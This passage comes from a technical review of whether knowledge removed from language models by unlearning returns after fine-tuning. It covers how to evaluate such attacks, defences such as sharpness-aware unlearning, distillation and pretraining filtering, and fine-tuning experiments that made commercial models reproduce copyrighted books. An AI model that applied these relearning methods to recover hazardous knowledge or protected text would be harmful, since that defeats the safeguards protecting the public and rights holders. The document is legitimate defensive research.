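An outsider may not know where RMU acted, so the 9% may be closer to what they would get from the first procedure. A developer who wants to know whether the knowledge is gone should use everything known about the method.

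### Searching for the strongest attack

The choice of training text can matter just as much. General background text in English raised Hu and colleagues' gradient-ascent model from 24.7% to 47.8% on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Similar text in German raised it to 43.8%, but gibberish left it at 25.1%, so someone who tried only gibberish would have found no sign of the knowledge.

An experimenter therefore has to vary the text, the amount of text and the training conditions, and report the highest recovery found. In TRIAGE's relearning test, Ataee and Triantafillou used only one fixed amount of training, and they say that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. Equal training is useful for comparing methods, just as equal numbers of steps helped Yoon and colleagues compare relearning texts, but it can't establish how much knowledge any one model still holds.

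*Erase or Hide?* (2025) comes closer to a proper search. It fine-tunes on two fractions of the forget set under several training conditions, tracks the score on the rest of the forget set throughout training, and reports the highest value. It does the same with a general instruction-following dataset that has no special connection to the forgotten material. It runs each attack three times and averages the results.

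The length of training can also change the result. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), the experimenters looked for the strongest benign relearning they could achieve, even if it harmed the model. They fine-tuned on two of five forgotten topics and asked 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The paper concludes that little came back beyond the topics supplied, which is fair because the highest score is only 15%. However, that score is three times the one at 200 steps, so a shorter test would have found less recovery. With so few questions, the rise could still be partly chance.

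Luck inflates the highest score from several attempts. If a model guesses at random on a four-choice test of 157 questions, the size of each of Deeb and Roger's test sets, its score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The best of ten independent attempts would then average about 30% instead of 25%. The control model needs the same search so that luck raises both scores equally.

It also helps to know whether the attack can find hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested their attack on the model they had built to hide invented birthdays, which gives a rough estimate of $s$ in the formula above. Few other experiments include such a check.

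### What a claim of removal should report

A credible claim that unlearning has removed knowledge should report:

- the scores of the base model, the unlearned model and the relearned model, along with those of a control that never had the knowledge and went through the same fine-tuning;
- general ability and performance on neighbouring subjects, both before and after relearning;
- results in at least two formats, including written answers;
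- how widely the experimenters searched over texts and training conditions, and the highest recovery they found (for hazardous subjects, the breadth of the search is enough, without the settings that worked);
- whether the same attack recovers knowledge from a model known to be hiding it;
- the number of questions and runs, with a margin of error.

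## Can models be trained so that the knowledge does not return?

Several training methods make forgotten knowledge harder to restore, but nobody has shown that any of them removes it completely from a finished language model. Models that never learned the knowledge have withstood the most fine-tuning. This section covers methods that change the unlearning update, train against a simulated attack, build a new network or filter the pretraining data. Earlier sections covered three other remedies: paraphrasing the forget set, pushing the weights away from the base model and pruning selected weights.

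### Weights whose neighbours have also forgotten

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, look for weights at which the model has forgotten and would still have forgotten after any small change. Let $\ell_f$ be a forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, and $\ell_r$ the ordinary loss on the retain set. They solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

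The inner step finds the change $\delta$, of length at most $\rho$, that restores the most knowledge. The outer step trains the weights to withstand it. This is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that researchers first developed to help models do well on new data. For a small $\rho$, the worst change points along the gradient, so the first term is roughly

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert.$$

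Suppose two sets of weights both have a forget loss of 0.2, but the gradient has length 1 at the first and 10 at the second. Ordinary unlearning scores them equally. With $\rho=0.1$, SAM scores them 0.3 and 1.2, which favors the first, where the loss surface is flatter.

Fan and colleagues used NPO with SAM to unlearn WMDP's biology material from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on texts from the forget set. They also tried four other ways to flatten the loss: averaging it over random changes to the weights, averaging the weights from several points in training, penalizing the length of the gradient, and penalizing how quickly the gradient changes. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions; the base model scores about 64%.

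| Method | Unlearned | After 20 texts | After 40 texts | After 60 texts | After three passes over 20 texts | MMLU before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| NPO, random changes | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| NPO, averaged weights | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% | 46% |
| NPO, gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 57% | 45% |
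| NPO, curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 48% | 43% |

After 20 texts, the SAM model had regained 11% of the accuracy it had lost, compared with 45% for plain NPO. After 60 texts, the figures were 76% and 97%. SAM prepares the model for weight changes up to a fixed length $\rho$, and an attacker can change the weights by more than that. Increasing $\rho$ is difficult because Fan and colleagues found that a large value interferes with the unlearning.

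Plain NPO lowered the MMLU score from about 58% to 44%, and adding SAM lowered it by only two more points. An RMU model with SAM kept a score of 57% but resisted relearning less well than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute the weaker resistance to RMU changing only three layers, while fine-tuning can change all of them.

Models unlearned with SAM also recovered less of the forgotten knowledge when fine-tuned on 60 samples of news articles, school mathematics or film reviews. SAM may therefore be more useful against accidental relearning than against a determined attacker.

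Later results are less favourable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that SAM's benefits varied across settings and often came with a loss of ability. *SAUL* (2026) uses SAM differently, applying sharpness-aware updates to the retained material to minimize the loss on the retain set while meeting a required level of forgetting.

### Directions that many texts share

A model's activations vary far more in some directions than in others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* calls the directions of greatest variance the dominant components and the rest the minor components. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent changed the activations mostly along the dominant components. Fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but it reversed much less of the change along the minor components.

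The paper derives a formula for this from a simplified model of training. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in direction $k$, $t$ is the number of fine-tuning steps and $c$ is a constant, the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses is about

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t).$$

When fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only about 2% of the change in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The dominant components carry patterns that many texts share, so a relearn set affects them even if it omits the facts in the target set.

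The paper's method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant part of the activations $h$ before computing the unlearning loss:

$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle\,v_k.$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation, and the other $v_k$ are the strongest components. The loss then depends mainly on the minor components, so unlearning has to change those.

MCU is added to other methods. It gave the best results with MLP Breaking, which trains part of each layer to give outputs on forget-set text that are unrelated to its original ones. The paper also combined MCU with CIR, the method from the previous section that removes dominant components from the gradient.

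The relearning test followed Deeb and Roger's design, with the model fine-tuned on 80% of the forget set and tested on the rest. The table gives accuracy before and after relearning, with the share of lost accuracy regained in brackets.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% (94%) | 29.9% → 58.8% (85%) | 27.0% → 51.5% (59%) |
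| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% (82%) | 29.1% → 57.5% (81%) | 29.0% → 49.5% (52%) |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% (45%) | 22.1% → 29.7% (18%) | 32.7% → 39.4% (19%) |
| With both | 25.9% → 31.6% (18%) | 22.8% → 26.4% (9%) | 25.9% → 30.9% (12%) |

The combination has produced the best result so far among methods that adjust a finished language model. It worked on facts learned in pretraining, including the historical dates that Deeb and Roger had recovered after every unlearning method they tried. General damage to the model can't explain the result, since the MMLU score fell by at most 1.3 points, from 65.1% to 63.8%.

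CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU does little without it. The paper's preferred measure, the rise in accuracy during relearning, overstates MCU's contribution. On cybersecurity, adding MCU to CIR reduced that rise from 17.0 points to 5.7, but half of the reduction comes from a higher starting score. The model with CIR alone started at 20.2%, which is below chance. After relearning, the model with both methods scored 5.6 points lower than the model with CIR alone. If each score comes from one held-out fifth of Deeb and Roger's filtered questions, it covers at most 157 questions and has a standard error of nearly four points.

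MCU's effectiveness also depends on how many components it removes. On biology, the relearned model reached 36.7% when MCU removed only two components, which was worse than CIR alone, and 24% to 26% when it removed between 4 and 32. Removing the same number of middle-ranking or random directions helped less than removing the top ones, which supports the paper's explanation. MCU also reduced recovery in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models.

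It is less clear whether the facts are gone or only slow to return. In the formula above, the share reversed approaches 100% in every direction if fine-tuning continues long enough. But the paper also argues that the relearning gradients for minor components cancel out across different texts, so attackers couldn't reliably rebuild those components no matter how long they trained. A much longer attack could test this.

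### Updating whole matrices

Most unlearning experiments use AdamW, an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that scales the step for each weight separately. Choi and colleagues instead treat each matrix of weights as a unit. A singular value decomposition splits the gradient of a matrix into separate directions, with a strength for each:

$$G=U\Sigma V^\top.$$

Their spectral update keeps the directions but makes all the strengths in $\Sigma$ equal:

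$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top.$$

If two directions have strengths 10 and 0.1, an ordinary gradient step moves the matrix 100 times as far along the first, while a spectral step moves it equally far along both. Like CIR, the spectral step reduces the influence of the strongest directions. Choi and colleagues justify it differently, by showing that it suits the way these models normalize the inputs to each matrix. The exact decomposition is too slow for a large model, so they use three existing optimizers that approximate it, of which SOAP worked best.

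One relearning test fine-tuned unlearned models on 40 of the 400 forgotten TOFU question-answer pairs. By the end, the forgotten answers were harder to extract from models unlearned with the SOAP optimizer than from those unlearned with AdamW, whether the unlearning method was gradient difference, NPO or RMU. The model unlearned with NPO and SOAP stayed close to the retrained reference model throughout. If the score covers the 40 pairs used for fine-tuning, part of any rise is new learning rather than recovered knowledge, but the reference model was fine-tuned on the same pairs.

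Other abilities declined only slightly. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a utility score of 0.66 after NPO with either optimizer, compared with 0.67 for the reference.

Forgetting was less complete for knowledge from pretraining. On WMDP, NPO with SOAP lowered Zephyr's biology accuracy only from 64% to 41%, so some of the knowledge remained even before relearning. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) also links robustness to the optimizer, but it recommends a simpler optimizer, whereas SOAP is more complex than AdamW.

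### Training against a simulated attack

SAM prepares a model for one small change to its weights. Tamper-resistant training simulates a longer attack. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in 2024. As *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes it, each training round draws a fine-tuning attack from a prepared set, applies several steps of it to the current weights and measures how harmful the resulting model is:

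$$L_{\text{TAR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim A_{\text{train}}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}\left(\text{attack}(\theta)\right)\right].$$

Training then adjusts the original weights $\theta$ to make the attacked model less harmful. A related method, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning backfire.

The obvious weakness is that the developer has to choose the attacks in $A_{\text{train}}$ in advance, and a real attacker can use a different one.

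Later tests of TAR were mostly discouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two papers (Qi and colleagues, 2024; Che and colleagues, 2025) that both found TAR models resisted fine-tuning poorly, wrote much less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. *Deep Ignorance* left TAR out of its own comparison for these reasons and because TAR is expensive and delicate to train. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR added no resistance to relearning in their image classifiers.

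O'Brien and colleagues tested a method they consider similar to TAR. It combines circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's activations on forget-set text, with training against a simulated attacker who changes activations instead of weights. Fine-tuning on WikiText quickly undid the method's effect.

These defences are hard to compare because papers use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". It applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some of which include defences.

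Even a successful defence of this kind would face Deeb and Roger's objection to relearning time, since it might only slow the learning.

### Copying the behaviour into a new network

If knowledge survives in an unlearned model's weights, a developer can train a new network instead. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses an unlearned model as the teacher and a randomly initialized network as the student.

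Their first experiment shows why the student's starting point matters. They trained a small model (100 million parameters) on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English text alone. Korean was the ability to be removed. They then trained the first model to copy the reference model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the copy relearned Korean much faster than the reference. A student that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. The results were similar when the goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

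This experiment implies that any unlearning method that only changes outputs could leave the model with old weights that make relearning easy, even if the model behaves exactly like a retrained reference.

A developer doesn't have a perfect reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They made these teachers with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, and some students relearned nearly as slowly as a model retrained on filtered data.

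The quality of the teacher affected how well the student resisted relearning. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forgotten operations, while the MaxEnt teacher kept 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning.

A student model distilled from an unlearned teacher can train on unlabelled text that includes the unwanted subject, because it copies the teacher's poor predictions there instead of learning the actual next words. It has no old weights to recover knowledge from, so whatever it knows must come from the teacher's outputs, which may still contain traces of the unwanted knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that many unlearned models still ranked the right answer first among the options, and distillation copies the probabilities behind such rankings. A developer would have to check whether the student had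 learned the unwanted knowledge from them.

Training a new network costs far more than ordinary unlearning. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them and then repairs the model through distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise. With $\alpha=0$ the model is unchanged, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ none of the old weights remain. At $\alpha=0.6$, each weight keeps 40% of its old value. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but required more training to repair.

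At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, but it used 60% to 80% of the computing power that retraining takes, which is still a large amount.

These experiments removed broad abilities from small models and used text from the forget set as the relearn set. They measured how fast an ability returned, not whether the models recovered particular facts that were absent from the relearn set. Comparing those speeds with the reference makes them easier to interpret.

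The WMDP test was more realistic but less conclusive. UNDO made a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more resistant to seven kinds of relearning, after unlearning with either MaxEnt or RMU, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining.

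*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies distillation to a model that also processes images. After fine-tuning on 20% of the forgotten visual data, accuracy on questions about that material rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%, though it rose more when the fine-tuning set was larger.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data so that unlearning would not be needed. They used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those used in the last phase of training. A weaker version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from that last phase and restored about half of them. Running the classifier took less than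 1% of the computing power needed for training.

Researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out text about a hazardous subject. The models trained on the filtered data knew much less about that subject and showed no clear loss of general ability.

Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on the standard WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model assigns a probability to each answer separately, without seeing the options together. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. Such shortcuts also make other WMDP results harder to interpret, because relearning could raise a score by restoring test-taking habits as well as facts.

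O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by circuit breaking. They reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. Fine-tuning on WikiText for just as long did not change the filtered models' scores.

A model trained on filtered data has little knowledge of the subject to recover, so fine-tuning it on the forget set is not relearning in the usual sense. The attacker has to supply the knowledge and teach the subject from the beginning. Filtering makes this necessary, but it can't permanently stop the model from learning the subject.

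The filtered models also serve as a control that never learned the material, which most WMDP experiments lack. Training on WikiText did not improve their test scores, but it did improve those of the models protected by circuit breaking, so the extra knowledge must already have been in the latter models' weights.

O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a high barrier, because anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, and note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. But they don't know how the effort of collecting such text relates to how well it works.

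*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. It reports that this better balances removing unwanted abilities with keeping useful ones, and that the resulting models resist adversarial fine-tuning. The method also became more effective as models grew. The trend with size matters because O'Brien and colleagues' models were much weaker than other open models of their size, and their unfiltered model scored just above 50% on the standard WMDP biology test.

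### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The extra danger may be limited, since a person who can find the right document can also read it without the model.

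Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs precise information to explain a scientific technique, but not to be rude or to attempt a harmful request.

Teaching models false information didn't improve on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues added biology documents rewritten to include deliberate errors to the last phase of training, and this often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the documents helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

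Filtering only helps if the developer knows what to exclude before training. It can't remove a private person's details from a model that has already learned them. The token-level paper also describes filtering as imprecise, because its classifier detects text related to a subject instead of the exact text that creates a dangerous ability.

### Comparing the remedies

The table lists the remedies, but their results can't be ranked because the attacks differ in length, text and measure of success.

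| Remedy | Text used for relearning | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with SAM | 20 to 60 forget-set texts; also public news, reviews and mathematics | 11% of the loss regained after 20 forget-set texts, 76% after 60 | MMLU of 42%, against about 58% for the base model |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 80% of the forget set, tested on the rest | 9% to 18% of the loss regained | At most 1.3 points on MMLU |
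| Spectral NPO | A tenth of the TOFU forget set | Close to the retrained reference | Little loss of utility on TOFU |
| TAR | Harmful text in the simulated attacks; retain-set images in Siddiqui and colleagues' test | Little resistance in later tests | Expensive training, poor fluency and lost abilities |
| Distillation, including UNDO | Forget-set text | At best, as slow to relearn as a model trained without the material | UNDO: 60% to 80% of the computing power for retraining |
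| Pretraining filters | About 300 million tokens of forget-set text; also WikiText | Strong resistance to forget-set text, no change after WikiText | A new model; the filter itself adds less than 1% |

Lee and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons between two of these approaches. They applied the same fine-tuning to models unlearned with UNDO and models unlearned with a method that used SAM, on both Korean and arithmetic. After 500 steps, the SAM models had lost much of their resistance to relearning, while the UNDO models stayed closer to the model trained on filtered data.

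## What does relearning mean for models in use?

If other people can fine-tune a model, its developer can't rely on current unlearning methods alone to prevent them from recovering unlearned knowledge. If they can only send prompts, unlearning may still be a useful obstacle. The consequences of relearning also differ for hazardous knowledge, copyrighted text and personal data.

### From small models to commercial ones

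Most relearning experiments use open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind popular chatbots. Few experiments test larger models, though a 14-billion-parameter model regained most of the accuracy it had lost to RMU.

The closest evidence from commercial models concerns memorized books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, three large models from 2024 and 2025. The developers had trained these models not to recite copyrighted books, but nobody had applied unlearning to them. The experiment is therefore only an analogy, because it tests whether fine-tuning brings back text that a model has learned to withhold rather than text that someone has tried to remove.

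Unlearning is more like refusal training than it may seem. In Łucki and colleagues' comparison, the unlearning method RMU was easier to undo than refusal training, while another, NPO, was harder, so unlearning wasn't reliably more difficult to reverse.

Liu and colleagues cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt at about half its length. They fine-tuned the models to expand the summaries into the original text. They then tested the models on summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning and collected 100 attempts at each excerpt. The score is the share of a book's words that fall within a run of at least five words reproduced in at least one attempt, not counting phrases already in the prompt.

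| Test | Share of the book's words matched |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning, average of 81 books | 7.4% |
| Chance level: fine-tuned models' text compared with an unrelated book | 11.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the same author's other books, average of 30 books | 35.2% |
| Fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami, average of 51 books by others | 48.5% |
| Highest single result: GPT-4o on *Coraline*, after Murakami | 91.9% |

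The paper's headline figure of 85% to 90% comes from the best-memorized books, and the average is much lower. After training on Murakami, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words, some of which are ordinary English phrases. But GPT-4o also reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more, which are too long to match by chance. Its longest run from *The Hunger Games* was 467 words, while its longest from Han Kang's *Human Acts* was 15. Generally, the more popular a book was, the more of it was reproduced.

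The fine-tuning text didn't have to be under copyright. Liu and colleagues also trained the models on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. This worked about as well as training on Murakami, after which GPT-4o reproduced 72% of Atwood's book by the same measure. When the models were trained on machine-written stories instead, in the same number as the Murakami excerpts, the score rose only slightly and they reproduced almost no long passages.

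Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, so training on them may have reactivated a general ability to recall books. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only one target book, and the machine-written stories may differ from novels in style. Training on human-written novels published after the models were pretrained would test whether prior exposure or style explains the difference.

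Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-405B, which is about 50 times the size of the 8-billion-parameter models in most unlearning studies. Meta published this model both before and after training it as an assistant. The original model reproduced up to 92% of a book. The assistant version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Evidently, size alone doesn't stop fine-tuning from restoring suppressed text. No one has yet tested whether a model of this size would recover as much after unlearning.

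### Hazardous knowledge in open weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of the evidence on AI risks, notes that hosting sites can take a model down, but determined users can still find copies elsewhere. Anyone running the model can also switch off external safeguards such as content filters, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out. So any lasting protection has to be in the weights, where relearning can undo it.

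Policy documents have begun to take relearning into account. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's view that research on tamper-resistant models is promising but that robustness has so far been hard to achieve. The framework adds that unlearning has tended to obscure hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. According to the Singapore document, the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is a very low barrier by O'Brien and colleagues' standard.

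Ordinary use can also weaken unlearning without any fine-tuning. People often compress a downloaded model by storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits on their computer. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under 4-bit compression, and warns policymakers who might rely on unlearning to certify a model as safe. However, compression didn't restore the forgotten answers in the collapsed models that Xu and colleagues tested.

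Before releasing weights, a developer can attack the model as an outsider would. The Singapore document recommends assessing open models under malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models, which also had some protection against tampering, and reported that the fine-tuned versions didn't reach its threshold for high capability. This is OpenAI's own result, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that researchers still find it hard to evaluate such safeguards reliably.

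It is unclear who is responsible if a company accidentally restores hazardous knowledge while adapting an open model. The International AI Safety Report says it is unclear who should be accountable even when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes.

### Copyrighted text

Copyright disputes can depend on whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work and whether users can extract it. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London found no infringement in the UK because the image generator didn't store its training data. Liu and colleagues, who include Jane Ginsburg of Columbia Law School, argue that the court might have decided differently if it had seen evidence of copies in the weights. In that case, training a model in a country with permissive copyright law would offer little protection to a developer who distributes the model elsewhere.

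US courts in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* treated copying books for training as fair use. A key factor was the lack of evidence that the models' outputs reproduced the books. In an earlier case about Google's scanned library, the court called Google's security "impressive" and the authors' fear of leaks "hypothetical". Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer's fair-use defence could weaken if users can easily get around its safeguards.

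The same reasoning could apply to unlearning. If a developer makes a model forget a novel, but harmless fine-tuning later brings back long passages, the weights still held those passages and the safeguard failed. Hu and colleagues' experiment with memorized Harry Potter passages shows that this can happen, at least in a small model that learned the text through fine-tuning. Those rulings didn't address how a court would treat such a model.

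Someone who didn't have a book would struggle to extract text on this scale, because they would need a detailed summary of every passage, and GPT-4o had written the summaries from the books. But the models also produced text that the prompts hadn't described. Of the runs of more than 20 words that GPT-4o reproduced word for word, 40% came from a different excerpt of the same book than the one summarized in the prompt. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write in a particular style could therefore publish another author's sentences without realizing it.

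### Personal data and deletion requests

*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) explains how CNIL, France's data-protection authority, applies the European right to deletion to AI. The right covers training data, and also the model itself if personal data can come out of it, as is generally true of large language models trained on public sources. CNIL considers retraining without the data the most effective response, and a developer can handle several requests in one retraining run. If retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the system's outputs, provided the developer can show that users can't get around the filter.

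Whether a developer must act on a request depends on the harm to the person and the cost. In one of CNIL's examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a language model that correctly describes the functions of public figures. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining is expensive. In another, a model's answers include details of a person's insurance settlement, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. CNIL warns that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

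Relearning makes it harder to judge when unlearning is good enough. CNIL recommends checking what a generative model has memorized by sending it carefully chosen prompts, but an unlearned model can pass that check and still contain the data. Yoon and colleagues' experiment showed this when relearning brought back the invented authors' names. CNIL's guidance leaves open whether data that only fine-tuning can bring out still counts as data in the model.

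In an expert report on AI, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's national regulators, described techniques for removing personal data from models as the result of early-stage research. The EDPB (2026) then reviewed how organizations handle erasure requests in general and listed seven recurring problems. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose*, one of its non-binding recommendations is that organizations should verify that erasure has happened and be able to demonstrate it. A developer who relies on unlearning would need more evidence than a model's failure to answer a few prompts.

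Facts about private individuals may be easier to erase than facts about celebrities. In Hu and colleagues' lists of names, fine-tuning more readily recovered pairs that the model had seen more often, so it may restore little about a person mentioned in a single article. RWKU, the benchmark of real people, doesn't test this because it covers only famous ones.

When a developer updates a model with published weights, old copies don't change. CNIL suggests that developers require users by contract to run only a current version, and that they encourage people with earlier versions to delete them. Neither measure guarantees that the old copies will be deleted.

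### What a fine-tuning service can check

A company that offers fine-tuning can search its customers' text for passages from the forget set or for hazardous subjects. This would stop the most obvious attempts at relearning. But as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* notes in its review of earlier work, even seemingly harmless, unrelated text can restore forgotten knowledge.

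Such text also has many legitimate uses. Fine-tuning on general biology and on school mathematics both undid RMU, but a screen strict enough to reject these subjects would turn away teachers and tutoring companies. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through the developers' services, using the default settings and a task that would suit a writing assistant. A screener would have no obvious reason to be suspicious of Woolf's novels.

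Testing the model after fine-tuning is more promising, because the company doesn't have to guess which texts will restore the knowledge. It can question the model about the forgotten material before the customer gets access, and withhold the model if it can answer again. It can also repeat the unlearning, as Li and colleagues suggest. Either step adds cost to every job, and a test in only one format can miss recovered knowledge.

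The company can also filter the finished model's output. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Gemini often returned an empty response with the book's title and a notice that it had stopped because of recitation. This lowered some of its scores, but Gemini still reached 85% on *Sapiens*. Recognizing a hazardous fact in any wording is harder than matching the text of a known book. For personal data, CNIL prefers general rules against revealing it, rather than a blacklist of people who have objected, partly because gaps in a model's answers could show who is on the list.

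### When an obstacle may be enough

Unlearning can be useful without being permanent. In a closed model, it can be one of several barriers, all of which an attacker would have to get past. Most users can only send the model prompts, so they can't change its weights to make it relearn anything. Even if the company offers fine-tuning, it can inspect each job, close accounts and repair the model for everyone at once. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning service, but stresses that doing so is far cheaper, and can't be reversed, when the weights are public. In one case it cites, researchers did this to an open 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 of computing.

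Someone able to fine-tune a model may also be able to learn the forgotten material from public sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses a related measure, marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. Restoring forgotten facts may add little risk if they are also in textbooks or in another open model that never underwent unlearning.

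This is a serious objection to treating every successful relearning attack as a new danger. None of the WMDP experiments measured whether a relearned model helps someone more than a library or a search engine would. But benign relearning weakens the objection, because the attacker doesn't need to find or understand the forgotten material. Getting ten general biology texts takes much less effort than studying a specialized field. A relearned model might also explain and combine facts that a beginner would struggle to connect. The International AI Safety Report adds that small increases in marginal risk can accumulate over successive releases.

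The argument from public sources is weaker for personal data, because a deletion request concerns what a particular company holds, even if the information is also available elsewhere. Making recovery harder also doesn't prevent all accidental relearning, and a company may not notice when it happens.

Closed weights can also become public through theft. The International AI Safety Report reported no known case that was confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, but warned that security at some companies might not withstand a sophisticated attacker. A thief could run the model without the company's filters or account checks and fine-tune it as freely as if it had been published.
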